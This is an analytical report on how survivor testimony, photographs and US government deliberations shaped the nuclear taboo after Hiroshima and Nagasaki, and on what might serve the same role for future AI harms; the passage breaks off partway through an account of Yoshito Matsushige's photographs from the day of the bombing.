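# Survivor testimony, photographs and the nuclear taboo, and what could take their place for AI

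## The question, and what the nuclear taboo is

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Many scholars attribute this partly to a nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong and out of the question. A common view is that survivors of the bombings helped create the taboo by telling and showing the world what the weapons do to people.

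In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then British foreign secretary, applied this history to artificial intelligence (AI) in *Britain’s place in the new world order*, an essay for the London think tank Chatham House. Cooper wrote that international agreement on nuclear weapons came only after the world had seen their power at Hiroshima. The next sentence, quoted in The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, is "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act." A longer version of the passage, in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Загроза десятиліття* (2026) ("The threat of the decade"), adds that Hiroshima made people ask what would happen if the technology fell into the wrong hands.

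The passage describes the world's fear of the bomb's power and of who else might get one, but it does not mention the victims. It also makes a rather generous claim about the order of events. The United Nations did ask for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons in January 1946, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald recounts in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), but the treaty that limits their spread dates from 1968. The public could not have demanded rules much earlier than it did, because the bomb was a wartime secret until the day it was dropped on Hiroshima. So the comparison leaves open what, if anything, knowledge of the victims contributed to restraint, and what could make the same contribution for AI, where the catastrophe Cooper has in mind has not happened.

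### The bombings and the hibakusha

The Hiroshima bomb, a uranium weapon, exploded about 600 metres above the city at 8:15 in the morning of 6 August 1945, with the energy of 16,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb, which used plutonium, exploded about 500 metres up at 11:02 on 9 August, with the energy of 21,000 tons. These figures come from *A Brief Description* (2014), the handbook of the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, a Japanese-American institute whose predecessor began studying the survivors' health in 1947. The foundation estimates that half of the energy went into blast, 35% into heat and 15% into radiation. The blast wrecked wooden houses as far as 2 kilometres away. The heat burned bare skin out to 3.5 kilometres in Hiroshima and 4 in Nagasaki, and killed people without shelter within about 1.2 kilometres. Such burns caused an estimated 20 to 30% of the deaths.

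Radiation killed more slowly. People who had received a high dose vomited within hours, and over the next days and weeks they had diarrhoea, bled and lost their hair. Radiation does most damage to cells that divide quickly, such as those of the gut, the bone marrow and the hair roots. The most heavily exposed died within 10 to 20 days. Others died after a month or two, when their bone marrow no longer made the cells that stop bleeding and fight infection, so a person could survive the blast and the fires and still die in September. Photographs of flattened streets don't show this, and the outside world could learn of it only from doctors, the sick and people who had watched them.

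Estimates of how many people the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed differ by a factor of about two. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) finds that published figures cluster around two totals. The low total, about 110,000 (70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki), comes from work by the US government and military in the 1940s. The high total, about 210,000 (140,000 and 70,000), comes from a re-estimate by Japanese and international scientists in 1977. Almost all of these deaths occurred within several months of the attacks. The totals differ mostly because the two groups disagreed about how many people were in the cities when they were bombed. The later group added Korean forced labourers, commuters and others whom the wartime statistics had missed. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two totals, and advises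 writers to say whose estimate they are using. Sources that stress the military need for the bombings tend to use the low figures, while those that stress the suffering tend to use the high ones.

Hibakusha is the Japanese word for the survivors. According to the Hiroshima journalist Kana Kobayashi (2024), in *Did you know?*, the Japanese state issues a survivor's certificate to people who were in designated areas when the bombs fell, and to people who came within about two kilometres of the hypocentre (the point on the ground below the explosion) during the following two weeks. Those who did relief work, handled bodies or fell ill after the radioactive "black rain" also qualify, as do those who were in the womb. People who lost a parent or child do not qualify unless they meet one of these conditions themselves. Survivors living abroad, many of them Korean, long received less help than those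 in Japan. Some who qualify have never applied for the certificate because they feared it would harm their own or their children's chances of marriage. Some writers also use the word hibakusha for people harmed by nuclear tests.

The group is shrinking fast. The Associated Press' *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (2026) put the number of survivors at 91,105, about a quarter of the original total, with an average age above 86. The youngest were too small in 1945 to remember much. Local survivors' associations and victims of nuclear tests in the Pacific formed the survivors' main organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, in 1956. Tuoi Tre News' *Aging atomic bomb survivors in Japan weigh the future of peace movement* (2026) reports that it plans to decide by the summer of 2027 whether to dissolve.

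The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Announcement* (2024), which awarded the Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo, is the best-known statement of the view this report examines. It describes a global movement that arose in response to the bombings and made the human consequences of nuclear weapons known, until a norm developed that stigmatised their use. It credits the survivors with having "contributed greatly to the establishment of the nuclear taboo". As evidence, it cites the survivors' long work (thousands of witness accounts, yearly delegations to the United Nations) and the fact that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for nearly 80 years. This is a reasonable basis for a prize but weak evidence of causation, because nuclear weapons might have gone unused even without the survivors' work.

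### Norm, taboo, tradition, stigma

The citation uses "norm", "taboo" and "stigmatising" almost interchangeably, but much of the dispute depends on the differences between them. In Tannenwald's usage, a norm is a standard of right and wrong behaviour. A taboo is an especially forceful norm that protects people from conduct they regard as dangerous, and whoever breaks it is expected to face terrible or unknowable consequences. The nuclear taboo is a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons.

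This definition covers only first use, so a government that keeps nuclear weapons and threatens to answer a nuclear attack in kind has not broken the taboo. In this respect the nuclear taboo differs from the Hindu taboo on eating beef, which Tannenwald mentions for contrast. A government can also rely on another country's nuclear weapons without breaking the taboo, as Japan's does. Japan relies on American nuclear protection and, the Associated Press reports, has for that reason refused the survivors' request to sign the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

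"De facto" means that the prohibition does not depend on law. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty expressly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons everywhere. The World Court had found in 1996 that their use would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came later and binds only the states that join it.

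Tannenwald insists that the taboo is a belief about the non-use of nuclear weapons, as distinct from the long run of years without their use. Non-use may continue because leaders fear retaliation, have too few bombs or are lucky, without anyone thinking that use is wrong. The belief can also come before a long record of non-use. Political and military leaders were already speaking of a taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use. Showing that the taboo exists therefore requires evidence of what people said, thought and took for granted, not just a count of the years since Nagasaki.

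The rival reading accepts that nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945 but doesn't attribute this to a belief that using them is wrong. Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, would see a tradition of non-use, based on precedent, prudence and reputation, that leaders could abandon if it no longer served their interests. A related argument treats the line between nuclear and other weapons as a sensible convention among states that have no defence against nuclear attack. In most years both readings predict that no one will use nuclear weapons. Their predictions differ when a leader has something to gain from a nuclear strike and little to fear in return. Tannenwald holds that the taboo restrained leaders even in such situations. In an earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Tannenwald called deterrence as an explanation "either wrong or incomplete", while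 granting that luck had played a part and that the norm was not yet fully robust. The article concludes only that without the stigma there "might have been more" use.

The readings also overlap, which makes them hard to test. Suppose a president has no moral qualms about a nuclear strike but holds back because voters and allies would be revolted by it. The president is acting out of prudence, but the expected reaction exists only because other people hold the taboo. A document that records talk of "political costs" is therefore weaker evidence for the tradition reading than it looks. Survivors could have had an effect in exactly this way, through the opinions of others.

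Stigma marks a weapon as shameful in itself, however it is used. Tannenwald contrasts this with an older military view that technology is neutral and the target determines whether using a weapon is acceptable. A small nuclear strike on a warship far out at sea, with no civilians nearby, would not necessarily break the laws of war, and might be acceptable on the older view. A stigma on nuclear weapons rules out this strike along with all others.

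### The causal claim, link by link

The claim that survivors and photographs helped to produce the taboo has four parts, and some could be true while others are false. The first is that the bombs harmed people. The second is that somebody recorded the harm and the record reached people outside Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The third is that what those people saw and heard changed how they felt about the weapon and how they judged it. The fourth is that this change altered what leaders thought they could do.

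Medical research has established that the harm occurred. The death toll is disputed, but the causal claim does not depend on whether 110,000 or 210,000 people died. However, the harm did not produce stigma by itself. According to a figure Tannenwald cites, about 86% of Americans polled shortly after the war approved of the bombings.

The evidence for the record and its circulation is archival. It shows when someone wrote a testimony down or took a photograph, who kept it back, when it appeared and how many people could have seen it. Dates matter because a picture that first appeared in 1970 cannot explain a decision made in 1953. They also raise a difficulty for the Nobel citation. The Norwegian Nobel Committee itself writes that the survivors' fates were "long concealed and neglected", and Nihon Hidankyo was not founded until 1956, some years after leaders had begun to speak of a taboo.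 The early taboo may have had other sources, some of the material may have got out sooner than the citation suggests, or leaders may have seen material that the public did not. In Tannenwald's account, President Harry Truman ordered a halt to further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, when he received reports and photographs of the effects.

Researchers can use polls and experiments to study whether such material changes feeling and judgement. A poll can track opinion over decades but seldom shows why it changed. A survey experiment gives much better evidence of cause, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and can attribute differences in their answers to the story. But the respondents are ordinary people who spend a few minutes on an imaginary war, and most of them will never be asked to approve a nuclear strike.

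Studying the last link, from public judgement to leaders' choices, requires government records such as minutes, memoranda and diaries. The usual method is process tracing, following a decision document by document to see which considerations came up, who raised them and what changed afterwards. Tannenwald looks for the taboo in the way people talk about nuclear weapons, in laws and institutions, and in the changing policies of states. But leaders may give moral reasons for show, or hide them behind practical ones to avoid seeming soft. A taboo at full strength would also leave almost no trace in the records, because nobody would propose the forbidden option. Government records are therefore more informative about the years when the taboo was weak or contested than about the years when it is supposed to have been strongest.

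Even if every link held, we still wouldn't know how large the effect was. Tannenwald attributes much of the taboo to public pressure, but also some of it to Cold War propaganda, the conscience of individual leaders and habit. Only Hiroshima and Nagasaki have been attacked with nuclear weapons, and we can't observe what would have happened if the photographs had never been released. The nearest substitute is to compare nuclear weapons with other weapons whose victims were more visible or less visible, or that were subject to rules before they had any victims.

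### AI and the missing first link

For AI, the first step in the chain is missing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. Its machine-written entry on Cooper's warning, *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), describes the subject as potential future harms. Harms that have not happened have no hibakusha, no doctors who treated them and no photographs to publish or suppress. AI has already done damage on a smaller scale, and some people hope that a limited disaster could act as a warning shot and move governments before a larger one. Such a disaster would demonstrate only the harm it caused, so someone would still have to persuade the public that something much worse could follow.

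Anything that replaces testimony, whether a forecast, a film or a simulation, has to influence how people feel and judge without the authority of someone who was there. Doubting a survivor means calling a witness a liar or mistaken, while doubting a forecast is ordinary good sense. People who would lose money or power by acting on a forecast also have a motive to doubt it.

Cooper asked governments to agree on rules before a catastrophe prompted them to. They had not done so five months later, when Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to secure global guardrails against a loss of control over AI. The paper added that Britain would need the support of the United States and China.

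## What government records show about how the taboo formed

Process tracing begins by asking what a historian should find in the files if each explanation were true. In the 1999 article *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald applies this method to American leaders' decisions not to use nuclear weapons. If their reasons were purely practical, the records should show them weighing retaliation, escalation, targets and the number of bombs available, but not asking whether a nuclear strike was right or wrong. If a taboo restrained them, the records should contain what Tannenwald calls "taboo talk". In its weaker form, officials count other people's horror of the weapon as one more disadvantage of using it. In its stronger form, they say that using it is simply wrong, or that their country doesn't do such things. Tannenwald also looks at who had to justify their position. In 1945 the few officials with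 doubts about the bomb had to defend those doubts, whereas during the Vietnam War an official had to justify even thinking about a nuclear option.

Tannenwald counts leaders as evidence for the taboo whether they share it, resent it, or take it so much for granted that they never mention it. This is a weakness of the method, because few records could then count against the taboo except those in which officials reject a strike on practical grounds alone, though some of these exist, as the Korean case shows.

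In the 2005 article, Tannenwald describes four pathways by which the taboo developed. Social movements and international organisations put pressure on governments. States attacked the legitimacy of weapons that gave their rivals an advantage. Individual leaders held back, out of conscience or because they doubted that the weapons were useful. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike also made a later strike harder to justify, whatever the original reason for restraint, so the moral belief could have grown partly out of restraint that had other motives.

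### Truman

The earliest evidence concerns only Truman, who halted the atomic bombings on 10 August 1945. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, then secretary of commerce, on which Tannenwald relies, Truman then told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. The diary is fairly good evidence of his motive, since Wallace was in the cabinet and kept it at the time.

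It is much weaker evidence for the power of photographs. Tannenwald does not describe the photographs that had reached Truman. American troops had not yet landed in Japan, so the pictures were almost certainly taken from aircraft and showed ruined districts rather than burned people. The US government had also just learned of Japan's first offer to surrender, which gave Truman a practical reason to wait.

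Truman's later conduct suggests that his revulsion was real. Instead of letting the military keep the bombs, he put them under a civilian commission in 1946. He defended that policy by saying that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. During the Korean War the air force dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River and barely scarred it. The air force chief of staff reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and according to Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official, Truman refused to use one.

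But Truman's government never gave up the option of using atomic weapons. In a 1948 draft, the National Security Council, where the president and senior advisers discuss foreign and military policy, called it "imprudent either to prescribe or to prohibit" any weapon in advance. The policy adopted that September, which The President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952) reproduces, required the armed forces to plan for atomic war and left the decision to the president. Restraint therefore depended heavily on who the president was. Tannenwald accepts this and writes that if Eisenhower had held office before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

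If the harm at Hiroshima and Nagasaki changed the mind of anyone who could order a nuclear strike, that person was most likely Truman. But he learned of the harm within days through official channels, not from published testimony.

### The attempt to make nuclear weapons ordinary

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, did not share Truman's revulsion. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted the option of using tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) like any other munition. They complained in secret meetings that they did not have this option, and the records of these complaints are the best documents on the early taboo.

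The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) describes a meeting on 31 March 1953, when the Korean War was deadlocked. Deane Malott, one of seven civilian consultants, argued for using "a couple of atomic weapons" in Korea. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect on America's allies would be very serious, because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. He and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic weapon given world opinion at the time.

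The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Dulles repeating on 7 October his "often-expressed view" that they must "remove the taboo". At the same meeting, Eisenhower told the military to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not in "minor affairs". He said he would certainly use them if American security required it, but that nothing would upset the world so much as announcing such a decision now.

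Something clearly constrained these men, since they disliked it and had no reason to invent it in front of their own advisers. The minutes are weaker evidence of where the constraint came from. A staff member summarized both meetings, and he wrote the March summary a week later, so even the word "taboo" could be his. The reason Eisenhower gave in March was the allies' fear for their own countries, rather than pity for the dead of 1945. Neither passage mentions Hiroshima or its survivors.

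Eisenhower and Dulles then tried to remove the constraint. In April 1953 the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" on atomic weapons. Under a basic policy paper adopted that October, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" in a war. In *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, Smith (1953) told Eisenhower that the State and Defense departments already disagreed about what this wording meant. In December 1954 NATO adopted plans to use tactical nuclear weapons first against a Soviet conventional attack, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe. Dulles argued in public that atomic weapons merely continued a trend towards greater destructive power, and compared them with the Allied bombing of German cities. In 1957 he wrote that newer designs could confine most of the damage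 to their targets.

The campaign succeeded with the armed forces, which got the weapons and plans, but failed with the public. According to Tannenwald, Dulles told the council in May 1957 that world opinion was not ready for the use of nuclear weapons in local conflicts. He said that if the United States used them, others would see it as a ruthless military power, as they had seen Germany. He cited the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, whose deep religious feelings led him to think that using such weapons was wrong.

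This is unusually direct evidence of a moral objection reaching American policy. According to the minutes of the October 1953 meeting, however, General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, said Adenauer had agreed in confidence to let nuclear weapons be launched from German bases in a war. Adenauer may have changed his mind, or he may have accepted the use of nuclear weapons to defend Germany while thinking it wrong in a small war elsewhere. Either way, a leader could sincerely hold the moral view and still want nuclear protection.

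In August 1958, Eisenhower made the best-known remark from the end of the campaign, that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but not as powerful as world opinion in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Tannenwald takes the quotation from the historian Lawrence Wittner. Eisenhower was responding to enthusiastic reports about weapons tests, and world opinion was pressing him on testing that year. In July he had told Dulles that a political decision on tests would probably have to come soon (Greene 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*). In the same debate, Dulles called isolation a greater danger than a massive atomic attack (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*). He also worried that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would announce a halt to tests first and put the United States in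 an awkward position (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*).

The 1958 remark therefore shows that foreign opinion could change what the United States did in peacetime, but not that it would have stopped a president from ordering a strike in a war he was losing. In another, more relevant comment that year, Eisenhower told Dulles that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed "massive retaliation", the administration's policy of relying on nuclear weapons even in local wars.

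### The taboo came before the movement

The dates suggest that Hiroshima did not produce the taboo by itself. By Tannenwald's own account, the public was largely quiet about the atomic bomb until the early 1950s. Most Americans had approved of the bombings, and radiation did not become a major public issue until the 1950s. In October 1949, citizens of Hiroshima broke the American occupation's rules by holding the first rally to openly demand the bomb's abolition. For several years, then, most people knew that two cities had been destroyed but did not conclude that nobody should ever use the weapon again.

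The dates also fit poorly with Tannenwald's explanation. Tannenwald gives much of the credit to a worldwide grassroots movement, which spread from 1954 in response to hydrogen bomb tests and their fallout. American polls began to show a majority against first use at about the same time. But Eisenhower and Dulles were already complaining about a taboo in March 1953, so the movement cannot have created it. The movement can help to explain why the US government failed to remove the taboo in five years of trying.

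American officials did face hostility abroad before 1954. In November 1950 an official in the State Department's Far East bureau warned that the bomb had the status of a "peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". He wrote that the world would react to it quite differently from ordinary bombing, even if ordinary bombing could achieve the same military results. Later that month Truman gave the impression at a press conference that atomic weapons were under active consideration in Korea. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

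Some of this hostility was the work of governments looking for an advantage. Throughout the 1940s and 1950s, the Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb while building its own. It had the larger conventional army, so a ban would have weakened it less than the United States. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started the Stockholm petition against nuclear weapons, which Tannenwald says 500 million people signed. China's leaders backed it, hoping to discourage an American nuclear strike in Korea. American diplomats dismissed the Soviet proposals as propaganda but felt they had to take part in disarmament talks for the sake of appearances, which helped keep the subject under discussion.

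In 1945 the American official Vannevar Bush drafted a phrase about weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", with biological weapons mainly in mind. In 1948 a UN commission used the term "weapons of mass destruction" to put atomic bombs in the same category as radioactive weapons and lethal chemical and biological weapons. The classification mattered because the military case for the bomb was that it was simply a bigger explosive.

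A sceptic could conclude that the early taboo was mostly a success of Soviet propaganda. Tannenwald argues that the propaganda worked because it matched what activists, developing countries and many ordinary people already thought, and that Washington could otherwise have dismissed it. That is plausible, but the documents do not show how much anti-nuclear feeling would have existed without the propaganda.

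Survivors play a small part in this account. In a 2010 interview about the 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald listed the taboo's causes as the grassroots movement, antinuclear politics at the United Nations, the risk of escalation and the conscience of individual leaders, but did not mention survivors. The omission does not seem to reflect a lack of sympathy for the antinuclear cause, since Tannenwald recalls in the book's preface having belonged to the movement to freeze the nuclear arms race.

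The victims appear in the record indirectly. After reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, officials in Washington began to fear that people would class the bomb with poison gas. Harvey Bundy, a former aide to the secretary of war, wrote in 1946 that planners had set the height of the explosions to limit radioactive poisoning and avoid that comparison. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks this is probably untrue, because officials had given radiation little thought before Hiroshima. If he is right, Bundy's account is evidence of how uneasy officials had become afterwards.

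The victims' race also mattered to American officials. After Truman's press conference in 1950, Washington received reports that officials in poorer countries were saying the United States would use nuclear weapons on Asians but not on Europeans. In 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned President Lyndon Johnson that a nuclear attack on China would expose the United States to the same charge. The accusation was powerful because the only people attacked with nuclear weapons had been Asian. American officials were worried here by the fact of the bombings and the identity of the dead, which people could know without hearing a survivor speak.

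### Deterrence and doubtful usefulness

Deterrence explains non-use by fear of retaliation, and doesn't require anyone to believe that nuclear weapons are wrong. This explanation is very strong for the later Cold War. In a late-1950s record published by the National Security Archive, Dulles doubted that the United States could survive massive use of nuclear weapons. He said an exchange with the Soviet Union might make the whole Northern Hemisphere uninhabitable. *The Nuclear Taboo* accepts that deterrence explains the two superpowers' restraint towards each other from about that time.

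Deterrence may also explain more of American restraint in the early 1950s than Tannenwald allows. According to the October 1953 minutes, Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, reported that the Soviet Union could launch an atomic attack on the United States "tomorrow" if it accepted the risk and committed everything it had. Eisenhower added that in some places a nuclear strike would look like the start of a global war. The allies objected partly because they feared Soviet retaliation, since Soviet bombs could reach Western Europe more easily than America. When Eisenhower deferred to their fear of becoming the battleground, Soviet deterrence was therefore influencing American policy through the allies.

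Tannenwald replies by pointing to cases where the target had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991. Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands War in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Deterrence also fails to explain why countries without nuclear weapons so often attacked countries or forces that had them, as China did in Korea and Argentina did in the Falklands. Perhaps they expected the taboo to protect them.

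The taboo is not the only possible explanation for these cases, because leaders may have thought the weapons would do little good. Korea supports this reading best. Early in the war, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, said they had too few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe and too few good targets. They also feared that an indecisive atomic strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. General J. Lawton Collins, then chief of staff of the army, told a meeting of diplomats and military chiefs that he was "very skeptical" about using atomic weapons tactically in Korea, according to an extract published by the State Department. He argued that the Communist troops had dug in along a 150-mile front, and that tests a week earlier had shown that well-entrenched men could be very close to an explosion and come out unhurt. He did not appeal to a taboo.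 Eisenhower also admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets.

Tannenwald questions whether such judgements were purely practical. Officers who favoured atomic weapons tended to find suitable targets, and those who opposed them did not. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group found many large targets, but also that the troops were unprepared for nuclear warfare. Tannenwald traces this partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as a normal weapon, so on this view the stigma had already shaped the practical facts that people later cited.

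This point about readiness is fair, and it also applies to the enthusiasts, who may have seen targets because they wanted to. It is less convincing against Collins, whose doubts rested on a test result. When moral and practical reasons support the same conclusion, the minutes cannot show whether either would have been enough alone.

### Korea and Vietnam as tests

The absence of nuclear strikes in the Korean War is weaker evidence for the taboo than it seems. The American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 by 1953, so a shortage of bombs no longer explained restraint. The Joint Chiefs thought that atomic strikes outside Korea would be highly advantageous. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, in case the peace talks failed. As Collins outlined it, American forces would first use mustard gas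 to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then hit them with atomic weapons. A few weeks later China accepted terms that were acceptable to the United States.

So nobody had made a final decision against using the bomb. *The Nuclear Taboo* credits the taboo with preventing a casual resort to nuclear weapons and allowing more time for a settlement. This is a weaker claim than saying the taboo prevented an attack, and it is about as much as the records support.

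One Korean War document clearly separates the bomb's military usefulness from its effect on America's moral standing. In November 1950, Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, wrote that an atomic strike on purely military targets could work and would do little harm to civilians. According to *Containing the Atom*, he still advised against it because it would have worldwide repercussions and could put the United States at a moral disadvantage. He was concerned about the country's reputation, which was at risk because other people objected to the bomb.

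Vietnam is a harder test for the rival explanations. The United States lost a long war there without using nuclear weapons, against a country that had none. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in that decision. Ports, bridges, railways and supply routes could all have been nuclear targets.

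Two kinds of evidence point to a moral barrier to nuclear use under Johnson. The first is recollection. At a conference in 1997, Robert McNamara, Johnson's secretary of defense, insisted that he and his colleagues had thought nuclear use militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable, and that world opinion had not influenced them. Tannenwald finds the claim about world opinion implausible, given how much opinion affected the rest of the war. McNamara also had reason to remember himself as opposed to nuclear use, since that had long been the respectable view by 1997.

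Documents from the time are more reliable. In November 1964 McNamara said he could not imagine a case in which the United States would consider nuclear weapons. A White House memorandum of September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war, and called the last, making a wasteland in southern North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968, with American marines under siege at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington quickly shut it down for fear of a leak. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, had met the same attitude in 1965. He told State Department planners about designs in which a nuclear explosion would propel metal or conventional explosives at the enemy, with only conventional effects on the target. The planners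 rejected all of them, including one in which the explosion would take place in the United States.

Cohen's story is the clearest evidence of stigma in the records, if he remembered it accurately. The planners objected to a nuclear explosion as such, even though its effects on the target would have been the same as those of ordinary weapons. The risk of a wider war with China, which greatly worried McNamara, was a serious practical reason for restraint in Vietnam. That risk could explain why the planners did not want a nuclear war in Asia, but it explains less well why they would object to an explosion thousands of miles from the battlefield.

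The next president, Richard Nixon, seems to have had no such scruples. He later said he had rejected nuclear weapons because the uproar at home and abroad would have damaged American foreign policy on all fronts. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few associates prepared Duck Hook, a plan to escalate the Vietnam War sharply, possibly with nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after mass protests that October. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo bound him because other people held it. But the protesters were marching against the war, and Duck Hook also included heavy conventional bombing, the mining of harbours and a ground invasion. Its cancellation shows that the public could restrain a president who wanted to escalate, but it is unclear how much the nuclear part of the plan contributed. Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered nuclear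 use in any concrete crisis.

The 1991 Gulf War is weaker evidence of a taboo. President George H. W. Bush decided in advance not to answer an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear weapons, and his chief of staff reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that". But American conventional forces were so strong that the United States had no need for nuclear weapons. Tannenwald answers that governments had developed conventional alternatives partly because of the stigma. This is probably true, though a government afraid of escalation would have developed them too.

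### A tradition instead of a taboo

The political scientist Scott Sagan accepts the pattern of non-use but calls it a tradition. He attributes it more to lasting material factors and worries about setting a precedent than to a taboo that leaders have internalized, an argument Tannenwald sets out to answer. T. V. Paul, also a political scientist, emphasises reputation. He argues that the weapon's terrible effects make leaders fear for their country's standing if they use it, and that breaking an established record of restraint would also damage that standing. The victims can matter in Paul's account because knowledge of what the bomb does to people is part of why using it would be so damaging to a country's reputation.

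The tradition reading has trouble explaining the early years, because a precedent cannot restrain anyone before it exists, and officials were already speaking of a taboo in 1953, less than eight years after Nagasaki. Tannenwald found only scant evidence that leaders in the Korean War worried about showing that nuclear weapons were usable. The new Joint Chiefs of 1953 worried instead that Korea had set a precedent of non-use that would constrain them. Korea did become a precedent, and Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* dates the whole tradition of restraint from that war. Sagan and Paul's account fits better from the 1960s on, when leaders had a record of non-use to protect and were beginning to worry about more countries getting the bomb.

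Sagan also proposes telling a taboo from a tradition by its robustness, since a tradition breaks easily when someone violates it. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo could pass this test, because a strike by terrorists or an outcast state might increase revulsion and lead to stronger rules, but concedes that it is more fragile than the taboos on incest or paedophilia. Even a limited strike, Tannenwald adds, might destroy it by making later ones seem legitimate. By Sagan's standard, that puts it somewhere between a tradition and a taboo. The documents also fit a mixed answer, since Truman and some of Johnson's advisers thought a nuclear strike was wrong, while Eisenhower and Nixon mostly thought that other people would not forgive one.

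### Hiroshima as a reason to arm

The bombings also made governments want the weapon. The Soviet Union had been working on an atomic bomb on a modest scale during the war. In a decree of 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, its leaders made the project a top priority and put it under a special committee headed by Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Stalin already knew about the American project from Soviet spies, but Hiroshima showed him that the bomb worked and that the United States was willing to use it. He would probably have built one eventually in any case, but the date of the decree is strong evidence that Hiroshima made him hurry.

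Other countries drew the same lesson as the Soviet Union. An American air force study of October 1945 concluded that the atomic bomb had added a weapon to strategic bombing without changing the basic idea, and early plans involved dropping it on enemy cities, as in Japan. *The Nuclear Taboo* notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military technology. This doesn't contradict a taboo on first use, but it does mean that some people concluded from the same event that the weapon was intolerable, while others concluded that they had to have it.

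A few drew a third lesson, that the bomb was worth using. Westmoreland, defending his interest in nuclear options at Khe Sanh, pointed out that the United States had sent Japan a message with the atomic bombs of 1945, and thought a few small nuclear weapons might have quickly ended the war in Vietnam.

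## What survivors told and photographs showed, and who saw them

When Eisenhower and Dulles complained about a taboo in March 1953, John Hersey's account of six Hiroshima survivors had been in print for more than six years. Photographs of burned schoolchildren from the day of the bombing had reached American magazine readers only the year before. The survivors did not yet have a national organisation. So only a few early publications, and whatever officials saw in private, could have contributed to the taboo by then. Later material could only have strengthened or sustained it.

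### Five photographs from the day

Yoshito Matsushige, a 32-year-old newspaper photographer, took the only known photographs of the destruction in Hiroshima on the day of the bombing, 6 August 1945. *Atomic testament* (Wargowski, 2025) reproduces them with his account. Matsushige lived about 2.7 kilometres from the hypocentre and escaped with minor cuts from glass. He set out for work with one camera and enough film for 24 pictures. Fires blocked the way, so he turned back to Miyuki Bridge, 2.3 kilometres from the hypocentre. Burned schoolchildren had gathered there, with skin hanging from their backs and arms. They had been working outdoors when the bomb exploded.

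He hesitated for about 20 minutes before he took a picture, then moved a few metres closer and took another. He remembered tears clouding the viewfinder, and thinking how angry the injured must be that he was photographing them and not helping. He took only seven pictures in ten hours, and two did not come out. The three others that did show his wife clearing rubble from the family barbershop, the ruins of a fire station, and a bandaged policeman handing out ration certificates.

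Near the centre of the city Matsushige looked into a burned streetcar and saw 15 or 16 bodies lying on top of one another. He put his hand on the camera but took no picture, because he felt sorry for the naked dead and newspapers at the time could not print photographs of corpses. He then walked for almost three hours through the worst-hit district without taking a photograph. His pictures therefore come from more than two kilometres out and leave out the worst of what he saw, including the streetcar, which we know about only because he talked about it.

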